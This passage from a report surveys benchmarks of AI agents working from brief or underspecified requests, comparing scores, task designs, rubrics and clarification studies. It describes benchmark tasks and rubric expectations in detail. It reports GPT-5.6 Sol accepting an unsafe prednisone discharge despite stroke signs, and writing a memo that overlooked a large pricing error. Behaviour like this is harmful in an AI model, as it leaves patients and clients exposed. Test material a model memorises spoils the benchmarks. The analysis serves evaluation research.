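Results were less consistent across repeated attempts when the goal was ambiguous. With the full request, 85.0% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts, and 67.0% succeeded every time. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 39.7% and 10.8%. So of the combinations that succeeded at least once, about 79% succeeded every time with the full request, but only 27% did with the ambiguous goal. When a system both succeeds and fails with the same prompt, some of its successes are probably guesses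 that happened to match the hidden goal, although harder tasks also produce less stable results.

The ranking of the systems changed considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full requests, but they averaged 17.0% and 13.6% across the six reduced versions, behind DeepSeek V4 Flash (24.8%), GLM-5.3 (23.7%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (19.5%). DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranked last with full requests, ranked first when the goal was missing. Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

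One possible explanation is that the GPT models stopped to ask more often and lost credit for it. Huang and colleagues have an estimate that bears on this. For each run in which the agent asked for clarification, they replace the result with the same system's average on the full version of the task:

J′ = (1 − C)J + CF

where J is the observed success, C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, and F is the average with the full request. The adjustment leaves the average order of the five models unchanged, so unanswered questions do not explain why the GPT models fell behind. It does change the order of the harnesses, because agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the others. NullClaw moves from 2.3 points behind the Codex harness to 6.4 points ahead.

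On this estimate, success on tasks with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, while success on tasks with missing or ambiguous constraints rises by only about 3 points. An agent that isn't told what to produce can see that it needs to ask, but it has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists.

The estimate assumes that the user's reply would restore every missing detail and that the agent would then perform as well as it did with the full request. It also ignores any violation the agent committed before asking. No one answered the agents' questions in this experiment, whereas LHAW gives agents a tool for questioning a simulated user.

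### SWE-bench issues as developers would write them

Software tasks show much smaller falls. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) selected 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' recorded sessions with coding agents, and classified the information in each request. About 64% contained only a statement of the problem, compared with 2.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Only 5.4% of the developers' bug reports described the desired behaviour, compared with 73.5% of those in the benchmarks.

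People typed the 718 requests themselves. Kim and colleagues discarded another 871, more than half of the coding requests they had selected, mostly because a language model or another tool had written the text. The discarded requests included 523 plans drafted by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some coding agents therefore receive detailed plans written by software, so the typed requests alone may understate how much information agents usually get.

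GPT-5.4 wrote the benchmark's requests by sorting the sentences of each SWE-bench issue by type of information and rewriting them in a casual, direct style. The requests keep the problem statement and sometimes a few extra details, such as a link. One begins "Fix interactive SpanSelector forcing the axes limits to include 0", followed by a sentence about the effect on the chart and the name of a developer to notify. The benchmark has 381 tasks, half bug fixes and half feature requests. A solution must still pass the original tests.

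All seven models solved fewer tasks from the short requests. Solve rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.0 for MiniMax M3 (34.1% to 30.1%) to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (53.9% to 45.9%). They fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest coding models of 2026, which may be better at inferring the missing details.

They also report that the ranking changes: MiMo V2.5 Pro rises from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus. This is much weaker evidence than the reversals in AM-BENCH. MiMo scored 49.1% to Qwen's 50.1% on the original issues, and 44.0% to 43.5% on the short ones. Kim and colleagues find a significant 3.7-point shift in the gap between the two models when they count a task as solved if at least two of three attempts succeed, but the shift in average scores is only 1.5 points. It is safer to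 treat the models as tied on both versions.

The more useful part of the study removes one kind of information at a time. Earlier work, such as *Saving SWE-Bench*, had changed the length, content and style of issues together, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. Kim and colleagues tested four models and found the following for bug fixes:

- Rewriting the issue in a casual style, with all the information kept, changed the average by 0.0 points.
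- Removing additional details, the software environment and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered it by 1.8 points in total.
- Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered it by a further 8.0 points, with a significant fall for every model.

For new features, removing the user's motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clearly significant for only one model. Bug reports that gave the problem and the desired behaviour also produced better results than those that gave the problem and miscellaneous details. The content of a request therefore matters more than its length, and a figure such as GDPval's 42% is hard to interpret without a list of the details removed.

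Some of the desired behaviour is easy to infer from a short request. If a program forces a chart's axis to include zero, the user presumably wants it to stop. Another short request is less clear. It asks for a fix to Sphinx, a documentation tool, because Sphinx reports a duplicate when two glossary terms differ only in capitalisation. The user might want two separate entries, or might want Sphinx to merge them without reporting an error. An agent that chooses wrongly fails the tests even if its code works well.

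The built-in loss is probably larger for tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Kim and colleagues merged each Pro issue with its "requirements" section before sorting and removing information, so the short version can lack the sentences that the benchmark's makers added to make the tests fair. Agents still received the separate interface notes where a task had them, so they did not have to guess function names. Comparing the fall in scores on Pro tasks with the fall on Verified tasks, which never had a requirements section, would give a rough idea of how much this matters.

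Software agents also have far more to work with than an agent in AM-BENCH whose goal is missing. The short requests still describe what is wrong, and the project's code contains conventions, documentation and existing tests. The requests are not very short either, averaging 1,417 characters, close to the 1,427 of the developers' own messages. The average fall of 6.4 points would therefore be a poor guide to how much scores fall when a manager sends one line and an almost empty folder.

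### How much of the fall could an agent have avoided?

The same panel of professionals that tests whether a criterion is fair can also estimate the built-in loss. If ten accountants received the manager's line and the folder, and their summaries met 8.5 of the ten criteria on average, an agent that met seven could improve by about 1.5 criteria. The rest of its fall in score would come from choices that the accountants couldn't guess either. None of the four studies had professionals attempt the reduced tasks.

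Researchers could also grade responses to both versions of the prompt with a rubric that accepts every reasonable answer to the points the prompt leaves open. Any remaining fall in scores would come from details the agent could have found or should have flagged.

An easier check uses existing results. If any system succeeds in every attempt at the reduced request, the missing information was probably not essential, and other systems' failures on that task look avoidable. In AM-BENCH, this happened in 14.2% of combinations with ambiguous context, 10.8% with ambiguous goals and 3.4% with missing goals. However, a system can also succeed every time because its default choices match those of the task's makers. With missing constraints, none of the 2,880 runs succeeded, so there is no sign that any agent could have passed, and the result should not count as evidence of poor judgement.

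## What do benchmarks that start from a brief request show?

DAYJOB and a few other benchmarks start with a brief request, rather than removing details from a full one, and provide a workspace from which an agent can work out most of what the client left unsaid. Their scores show how often agents manage this, but not how much better the same agents would have done with a full request.

### Requests and workspaces in DAYJOB

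The shortest healthcare request in DAYJOB is "Please draft a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M." An M&M is a morbidity and mortality conference, where hospital staff review cases that went badly. Other requests specify the form of the deliverable but leave its substance to the files. In one, a colleague asks for two Word documents, one explaining why an insurer refused to pay for IVIG (an antibody treatment) and the other a draft appeal. The longer requests add background or more deliverables, such as a patient summary of at most 3,000 words with a separate version for the family.

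Finley and colleagues compare their tasks with GDPval's 220 public ones. Most of the finance figures cover the 50 finance tasks that are public.

| | DAYJOB healthcare | DAYJOB finance | GDPval public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 80 | 220 |
| Average request, in words | 49 | 81 | 337 |
| Average number of input files | 20 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Average hours for a professional | 13.6 | 16.6 | 6.7 |
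| Median number of criteria | 47.5 | 57.5 | 47 |
| Grader | A model | A model | Human experts |
| Main score | Attempts that meet every criterion | Attempts that meet every criterion | Deliverables at least as good as a professional's |

The shortest of the GDPval requests has 100 words, which makes it longer than 94% of DAYJOB's healthcare requests.

Every DAYJOB request follows the same preamble. Under its instructions, the agent may not ask questions and has to work out from the files what its job is, where it works and what it should hand in, then submit the version that the evidence supports best. The preamble therefore hints that the files contain what the agent needs, which reviewers check. A new employee might not get such a useful hint.

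Finding the relevant evidence takes some work. In a task set in a nursing facility, the patient's chart includes maintenance and fire-drill records. A proposal for 2026 comes with a site evaluation from 2019. Some evidence exists only in images, which an agent may have to extract from a PDF before viewing.

The rubrics reward actions that the request does not mention. They also contain prohibitions, which fail an attempt for making a particular plausible mistake. Prohibitions make up 16% of the criteria in healthcare (about nine per task) and 8% in finance (about five per task). They make it risky for an agent to list every conceivable problem in the hope of matching a hidden criterion. In the fund-report task, an agent that treats every unusual price as a reason to delay the reports will fail because it will also flag the share that had a stock split. But prohibitions only catch mistakes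 that the rubric's author anticipated.

DAYJOB's maker, Surge AI, sells training data and experts' work to AI developers. It benefits when a benchmark shows that leading models fail at professional work, because its customers pay to fix those failures. But outsiders can check much of the benchmark, because Surge AI has released all the healthcare tasks and 50 of the finance tasks with their rubrics, along with the software that runs and grades the agents.

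### A wrong price and a doubtful diagnosis

The sender in the fund-report task asks the agent to "let me know if there are any issues stopping me sending the reports". The sender describes the reports as business as usual and does not mention prices.

Someone had typed a table of ten share prices into an email, copying them from attached Bloomberg screens. The screen for one company, Nerovexa, shows a price of 261.200 in "ZAr", the abbreviation for South African cents. The table has "ZAR", which means rand. As a result, the reports list a holding worth about $260,000 at $26 million. To find the error, an agent has to compare the table with the screens and notice the lower-case "r", or question whether the holding could be that large.

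GPT-5.6 Sol found two other faults, both prices that broke the firm's rules on which sources to use. Together they understated the fund's value by $132,000. In its memo, the model recommended holding the reports and wrote that it had found no other reason to hold them. A manager who relied on this memo would have corrected the two small faults and then sent the client reports that still contained an error about 195 times as large.

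A longer request would not necessarily have prevented this. GPT-5.6 Sol treated checking the prices as part of the task and a wrong price as a reason to hold the reports, but it was not thorough enough. Only an instruction to check the currencies would clearly have helped, and that would have given away the answer.

In the discharge task, an urgent-care clinician wants the agent to read a patient's lab results before the patient goes home with prednisone, a steroid. Seven of the nine files are administrative forms. The clinician describes the case as "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary weakness of one side of the face, but the patient's chart lists slightly slurred speech, as well as neck pain after moving heavy furniture. These could be signs of a tear in a neck artery, which can cause a stroke. The chart also does not show whether the patient can wrinkle the forehead or close the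 eyelid, two checks that help doctors tell Bell's palsy from a stroke.

The rubric requires the agent to challenge the diagnosis, advise against prednisone until tests have ruled out a tear or another cause of stroke, and recommend urgent transfer to a hospital that can treat strokes. GPT-5.6 Sol raised a possible vascular cause in its written reasoning, then wrote, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary". It accepted as reasonable the plan to start prednisone and discharge the patient. A Grok model given the same chart recommended emergency evaluation and imaging of the blood vessels.

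GPT-5.6 Sol had enough medical knowledge to recognize the danger, but it treated a request to read the labs as a limit on what it should mention. It failed to infer what the clinician wanted but hadn't stated. This failure is easy to judge because any clinician would want to know about a possible stroke. The request is misleading as well as brief, however, and two more paragraphs of confident detail about Bell's palsy would probably have made the task harder.

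Grok 4.6 made a similar mistake when a colleague wanted a transfer summary for a patient going to surgery for debridement, the removal of damaged tissue, at an amputation wound. The chart describes an ulcer that fits pyoderma gangrenosum, an inflammatory disease that surgery can make worse. Grok 4.6 gathered the relevant facts but still recommended aggressive debridement.

Two of the finance examples are closer to ordinary errors of analysis. In one, a furniture retailer's forecasts add customer returns to sales for five stores instead of subtracting them, and Grok 4.6 recommended new debt based on the inflated earnings. With the signs corrected, the loan would break the retailer's agreement with its lenders. In the other, Qwen 3.8 Max counted electronic payments as printed checks, which gave 2,838 checks for 2025 instead of 138. It then recommended outsourcing the printing, although keeping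 it in-house was cheaper. Either trap could be used with a detailed brief without changing the files.

Finley and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the benchmark. They don't report separate counts for failures caused by misjudging the client's wishes, missing a fact and poor analysis. The grader gives a verdict and a reason for every criterion, so researchers could sort the failures by cause.

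### What the scores depend on

Finley and colleagues tested 30 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, five times on every task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest strict pass rates, 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. GPT-6 Astra came second with 11.6% and 21.5%. The median configuration passed 0.6% of healthcare attempts and 2.5% of finance attempts, and ten configurations never passed a healthcare task.

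The strict rule explains a large part of the failures of the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. It passes 37.8% of attempts in healthcare and 32.9% in finance if an attempt may miss one criterion, and 62.4% and 58.3% if meeting 90% of the criteria is enough. So in well over a third of its healthcare attempts, it met at least 90% of the criteria but not all of them. The median pass rate rises much less in absolute terms, to 6.4% and 10.4%, so most configurations fell well short under either rule.

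DAYJOB does not weight its criteria, so a 90% threshold does not simply make the test fairer. GPT-5.6 Sol's memo would still fail at 90%, because at least three of the 20 criteria in the fund-report task depend on finding the error in the Nerovexa price. In a rubric with 50 criteria, an agent could miss three because of an equally serious error and still pass. The relaxed scores therefore count as passes both work that a client could use after a small correction and work that could do real harm.

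The grader is an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.8, opens the delivered files and recalculates values itself. Finley and colleagues do not report how often its verdicts match those of human experts. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of criteria, and its errors were independent of each other, it would fail about 40% of flawless deliverables with 50 criteria under strict pass. A Claude model also leads the ranking, so a second grader built on another company's model would be a useful check, particularly on that model's 2.4-point lead in finance.

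Surge AI has since extended the benchmark of Finley and colleagues to tax, with 50 tasks and a median of 30 files per task. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the criteria. Even so, the best pass rates in late October 2026 were 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 9.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. With 50 tasks, these differences are too small to separate the models reliably.

### Why DAYJOB does not measure the effect of brevity

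GDPval and DAYJOB differ in nearly every row of the table above, so the difference between their best scores can't simply be attributed to shorter requests. An agent in DAYJOB has about 20 times as many files to read, some of which were included to mislead it. DAYJOB's tasks also come from two fields in which errors are expensive, whereas GDPval covers 44 occupations.

The average DAYJOB task takes about twice as long as the average GDPval task, though this comparison is rough. The people who wrote the healthcare tasks estimated the time by choosing from eight ranges, while GDPval's figure comes from professionals' reports of how long the work took them. The median healthcare task takes 5 to 10 hours, so a typical one may be about as long as GDPval's average of 6.7 hours. A minority of very long tasks raises the DAYJOB average.

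The difference in scoring rules is probably the largest obstacle to comparing GDPval with DAYJOB. In GDPval, a deliverable with several faults can still win if the professional's version has more. In DAYJOB, one fault is enough to fail, and there is no human pass rate for comparison. Many experienced accountants might miss at least one of the 57 criteria, in which case 23.9% would look less poor.

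Even within DAYJOB, the results do not establish that shorter requests lower scores. Finance requests are longer than healthcare requests, and 21 configurations scored higher in finance, which is consistent with such an effect. But the two sets also differ in subject, files and rubrics, and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest configuration, scored slightly higher in healthcare.

Anyone could run a more direct test with the public healthcare tasks. Professionals would write a second version of each request that states the deliverable, its readers, its form and the relevant files, but leaves the traps in place. The same agents would attempt both versions and be graded with the same rubric. At Claude Opus 5.5's average cost of $7.10 per attempt, five attempts at all 50 expanded requests would cost about $1,775 before grading. If Opus 5.5's pass rate stayed near 25%, most of the difficulty would come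 from the work itself.

The same problem is worse in a newer benchmark. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a set of long tasks from 11 fields, reports a best score of 12%. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes the finance task in *GDPx* as set in the purchase of a snack company, with about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. An agent that fails the finance task may have misunderstood the assignment or may never have found the right document.

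According to Under30CEO, GDPx's makers also criticize GDPval for giving models all the details they need in every prompt. This is slightly overstated, since GDPval's own graders rated 89% of its public requests as well specified. The GDPx scores support the view that agents do badly when they have to gather context at this scale, but they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from details the client left out.

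### Unstated requirements on a simulated phone

Failures on much smaller tasks are better evidence that agents have trouble with unstated requirements, because the agent has little to read and little to do. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 such tasks, which they call scenarios, around everyday requests to a phone assistant. They work at Labelbox, which, like Surge AI, sells data to AI developers. The scenarios fall into four categories:

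- Implicit reasoning (70 scenarios). A user wants to silence the phone during a medical appointment, but would still want calls from emergency contacts.
- Catastrophic risk (56). A user wants to delete old documents to free up space, but not active projects or files without a backup.
- Privacy and security (46). A user wants to forward an email thread to a new supplier, but not the internal comments about pricing.
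- Accessibility (33). A user with impaired vision wants help with video calls, and needs larger text, higher contrast and spoken guidance.

Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone from a text file that describes three to five apps or settings, what the agent can do with each, and hidden rules about the effects. The agent sees the request and the available actions but has to look up the current settings. When it has finished, GPT-5.2 checks the record of its actions and the final settings against the rubric, and the agent passes only if it meets every criterion.

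One user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting them is simple, but the phone is set to stereo, so each listener would hear only one channel, and the balance is far to the right, so whoever has the left earbud would hear very little. The rubric requires the agent to connect the AirPods, switch on mono audio, centre the balance and leave the podcast playing. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to restart it. In a run that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter print in full, an agent did all this in eight steps.

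The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios (±6.8 points). GPT-5 passed 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.5%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. More reasoning added only 1.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs and found that agents often acted without first checking the calendar, the connected devices or the accessibility settings. The agents also switched on a feature without the other settings it needed, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

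The pass rates don't measure how often agents fail everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected scenarios partly for being ones that agents failed. A model drafted each scenario and, whenever an agent solved it, changed it to make the agent fail. After human review, a scenario stayed in the set only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one met every criterion. If the filter used only the five models that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter name, every remaining scenario had between one and four passes in the filtering runs, so the five models' average pass rate in those runs had to be between 20% and 80%, however good they were. Their average in the published results is 37%.

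One advantage of the filter is that every scenario can be completed, since a model met every criterion in each one. The failures are therefore good evidence that agents can miss unstated requirements even when the task takes a few minutes and a single query would find the relevant setting. DAYJOB's failures alone don't show this, because its agents may have lost track of a fact among dozens of files.

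### Files, professional norms and private preferences

A short request can hide three kinds of information. In the request for the board summary, they would be:

- Information in the files. Last quarter's summary has a table by region, and a note from finance marks the ledger as final.
- Professional norms. No file tells the agent to warn the board about a figure that looks ten times too high, but a competent accountant would do it.
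- The client's private preference. The manager wants a single page because a director once complained about a long summary, and she has never written this down.

Without a conversation, a rubric can fairly test for the table and the warning but not for the single page, because an assistant who has never met the manager could only guess that the manager wanted one.

DAYJOB relies mainly on the files. Its reviewers check that the files are sufficient, and the preamble includes an instruction for the agent to look there. A careful reader can find both the cents on the Bloomberg screen and the patient's neck pain. Professional norms determine what to do about them, and the makers take those norms from experts in each field.

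Some norms are more widely shared than others. In one of the tax tasks, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. She can exclude up to $250,000 in gains from tax if she lived there for two of the five years before the sale, and both dates meet that condition. The makers also expect the agent to warn her that she will lose the exclusion if the sale is delayed past August 2027. GPT-6 Astra omitted this warning in all five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 included it every time. Many advisers would include it, because sales fall through and the loss could be large. But Astra answered the question correctly, and leaving out a deadline seven months after the later sale date is a smaller mistake than overlooking a possible stroke.

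The criterion in the fund task that rejects a hold "until someone confirms the currency" is also debatable. The screen already establishes the currency, and confirming it would not correct the report, which supports the criterion. But a manager who read such a memo would probably understand that the price needed correcting if it turned out to be in cents. If so, the criterion tests the agent's wording more than its judgement.

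Finley and colleagues state some preferences that would otherwise be private. The fund request specifies a short memo in a plain-text format, and the request about the insurer specifies Word. The team describes its review as three layers that check for correctness, completeness and solvability, but does not say whether any reviewer did the work before seeing the rubric. Without that step, a reviewer could easily mistake the task author's habit for a professional norm.

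*Implicit Intelligence* uses the phone's settings and apps in place of files. Two experts checked each scenario to confirm that the agent could discover the requirement and that the requirement reflected shared expectations rather than the author's own. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that expectations may differ by culture, age group and technical experience.

The AirPods scenario shows how hard it can be to keep preferences out. The balance is an accessibility setting, and a user with weaker hearing in one ear might have moved it to the right on purpose. Centring it still makes sense so that the colleague can hear, but the user may want the old value back afterwards, and the rubric does not check whether the agent restored it or mentioned the change. In another example, from the instructions to the drafting model, a user wants the phone muted during a doctor's appointment and has a nap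 alarm set for that afternoon. Most people would want the alarm silenced too. If it were a reminder to take medicine, users would disagree, and the agent could not tell from the phone's settings what this user wanted.

Neither benchmark lets the agent ask clarifying questions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter defend this by arguing that many assistants run in the background, where users do not want interruptions, and that asking good questions is a separate skill. That is reasonable for the earbuds, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds. But when a choice depends only on the client's preference, a benchmark without a conversation should state the preference in the request or accept every sensible option. A rubric for the board summary could then accept one page or three, as long as the directors can find the total.

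## How much is recovered when the agent can ask questions?

An office assistant who doesn't know how to treat late returns in the board summary can ask the manager, but DAYJOB doesn't allow this. In tests by Huang and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, agents sometimes asked questions but nobody replied, so the clarification estimate in AM-BENCH had to assume that a reply would recover everything lost. Other benchmarks add a simulated user, a language model that plays the client and answers the agent's questions.

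### What the simulated client knows

In LHAW, Pu and colleagues give the agent an extra tool called `ask_user`. When the agent asks a question, a second model (GPT-4.1 by default) receives the question, the full request, the reduced request and a list of the removed details. It writes a short reply, and the agent continues.

Benchmarks differ in their reply policy, the rules for answering the agent's questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) returns a stored answer if the question targets a registered gap, and otherwise the words "irrelevant question". The simulated travellers in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) only hint at what they want. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that use websites, the model answers in character, for example as a retired person in no hurry.

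Suppose the agent asks how to treat goods returned in October. Under each policy, the manager would reply roughly as follows.

| Reply policy | If the full request settles the point | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | "Deduct goods returned by 15 October." | She isn't sure, or leaves it to the agent's judgement |
| Trinh and colleagues | The stored answer | "Irrelevant question" |
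| Qian and colleagues | "The auditors hate it when refunds turn up a quarter late." | A reply that reveals no preference |
| Li and colleagues | The answer, in the persona's own words | An answer based on the persona's profile, which can add a requirement |

Each policy contains specification choices about the client. The client in LHAW remembers every detail of what she wants and replies at once. A real manager may never have thought about late returns, and might answer a question about them with "What did we do last time?" But a real manager can also be more helpful than a simulated one. If the agent asks whether there is anything else it should know, she might remember that outside directors will read the summary. Such a broad question would probably get no useful answer in HiL-Bench.

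Pu and colleagues also tell the agent that the task may lack critical information, that the agent should ask for missing details, and that an automatic grader will check for exact answers. Few managers give such a warning, so agents probably ask less often in ordinary use.

### How LHAW removes information

The tasks come from three benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, MCP-Atlas (short tasks that require tools from outside services) and TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software company). In one task from TheAgentCompany, the agent has to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and save them in `april-payroll.xlsx`. Pu and colleagues process each task in four steps.

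1. A model, Gemini 3 Flash, divides the request into small segments of information, such as a file name or a date range.
2. The model scores each segment as 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task fails if the agent uses the wrong value) and for guessability (whether the agent could recover the value unaided). The priority of a segment is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of the output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because nobody could guess it. The name of the attendance file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could find the file by listing the folder.
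3. The model deletes one or two segments and tidies the grammar.
4. Agents attempt the shortened task several times, and the results determine its class.

A variant is *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails, *divergent* if some attempts succeed and others fail, and *benign* if they all succeed. If every attempt fails in the same way, a model judges whether the result properly completes the shortened request. If it does, Pu and colleagues discard the variant as a *new task*.

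The variants need testing because a deletion can look more serious than it is. One version of the payroll request no longer mentions calculating earnings but still requires a column headed "Total Earnings". Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. The final benchmark has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, 100 from SWE-bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany.

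### What questions recovered

The scores below are pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Source of tasks | Model | Full request | Reduced request | Reduced, with questions | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
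| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |

By asking questions, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 31 of the 53 points (58%) it had lost on MCP-Atlas. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points and reached 91%, slightly above its 88% with full requests. Pu and colleagues name this as the one exception to their finding that models generally did not recover everything they had lost. Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing on SWE-bench Pro, probably because it seldom asked. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in most attempts but gained only 6.5 points.

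Pu and colleagues compare how efficiently models ask by dividing the gain in points by the total number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07. With 100 variants, one point is one task, so Sonnet 4.5 needed about six questions to recover a task and GPT-5.2 about 14. This measure can make a model that rarely asks look better than it is. Gemini 3 Pro had the study's highest figure, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of attempts and gained 4.8 points.

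In another experiment, Pu and colleagues varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was. With the original prompt, it asked 186 questions, and its average progress through the tasks' checkpoints rose by 23.3 points. When told to interrupt a busy executive only if it would otherwise make a factual error, it asked 124 questions and progress rose by 16.7 points. When told that a supervisor was sitting with it and waiting for questions, it asked 266 and progress rose by 25.6 points.

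The last questions added much less than the first. The executive's 124 questions added 0.13 points each, the next 62 about 0.11, and the last 80 only 0.03. The last figure rests on a difference of 2.3 points, which could be chance, but the decline is what one would expect if the agent asks its most useful questions first.

A model judge also found quality problems with the questions in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts that contained one, most often because the agent asked several questions in one message. But a manager may well prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions, so counting this as a fault depends on another assumption about the client.

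### Why the falls in LHAW are not estimates for ordinary work

Pu and colleagues chose tasks that models could already do. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-bench Pro, they used a task only if every reference model had solved it at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 was a reference model for MCP-Atlas, so its 100% score with full requests is a result of how the tasks were selected. This selection makes sense for an experiment on missing information, but typical work would include tasks that agents fail even with full instructions.

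They also set the mix of variants. On MCP-Atlas, half are outcome-critical, 30% divergent and 20% benign. Without questions, Opus 4.5 passes 14%, 73% and 90% of these classes, which gives

0.5 × 14 + 0.3 × 73 + 0.2 × 90 ≈ 47

If 20% of the variants were outcome-critical and 50% benign, the same model would score about 70% without questions and 87% with them. Its fall would shrink from 53 points to 30, and its gain from questions would shrink from 31 points to 17, without any change in its behaviour.

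Variants are classed as outcome-critical because agents failed them, so a more careful agent might still find the missing detail in the files. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 passed none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the other 69 without asking questions, which is the pattern that would appear if the variants had been sorted by its own attempts. In that case, its 69% pass rate would be the share of easier variants that Pu and colleagues selected, and some of the 22-point gain could come from having three fresh attempts at tasks it had failed by bad luck. Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the 31 outcome-critical variants without asking anything.

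The experiment is good evidence that answers can restore a large part of an agent's score when it asks for the right details. A manager can't use it to estimate how much she loses by making a typical short request, or how much of that loss a conversation would prevent.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

The agents in HiL-Bench did much worse. Trinh and colleagues put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks, half in software and half in database queries. One query is about "quick" pit stops in motor racing, with no definition of quick. A task qualified only if reference models without the question tool failed it at least 95% of the time.

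Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in three attempts when it was given all the missing information, and 39.3% when it had to ask for it. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.0% and 17.3%. On the software tasks, Opus 4.6 fell from 69.1% to 9.4% and GPT-5.4 from 67.3% to 1.3%.

This is partly arithmetic, as with strict pass. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but an attempt can succeed only if the agent resolves every gap in the task. If a task has four gaps and the agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts.

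Trinh and colleagues therefore also report Ask-F1, which combines recall (the share of gaps resolved) with precision (the share of questions that target a gap):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, mainly because GPT-5.4 resolved fewer than a quarter of the gaps.

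An agent often has to start work before it can ask a good question. When Opus 4.6 could ask questions but not inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, an assistant would not ask about the suspicious figure for the western region before opening the ledger.

### When an answer comes too late

Waiting to ask does harm if the agent builds on a wrong guess in the meantime. To measure this harm, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 variants from LHAW and switched off the question tool. They inserted the missing detail in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model normally needed with the full request. In two further conditions, the agent either had the full request from the start or never received the detail. Each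 condition had three attempts.

The table gives pass@3 in per cent for missing goals (what to produce) and missing inputs (where to find the data).

| Missing detail | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
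| Input, SWE-bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal at the start helped almost as much as having the full request, but most of the benefit was gone if the agent learned it 30% of the way through the task. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. The samples are also small, and the fall in success rate from 78% to 50% is a drop from 14 successes to 9 among 18 model-task pairs.

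Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound on the value of information:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the value of the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. This is true of a sent email, but less true of a spreadsheet or a program, which the agent can revise.

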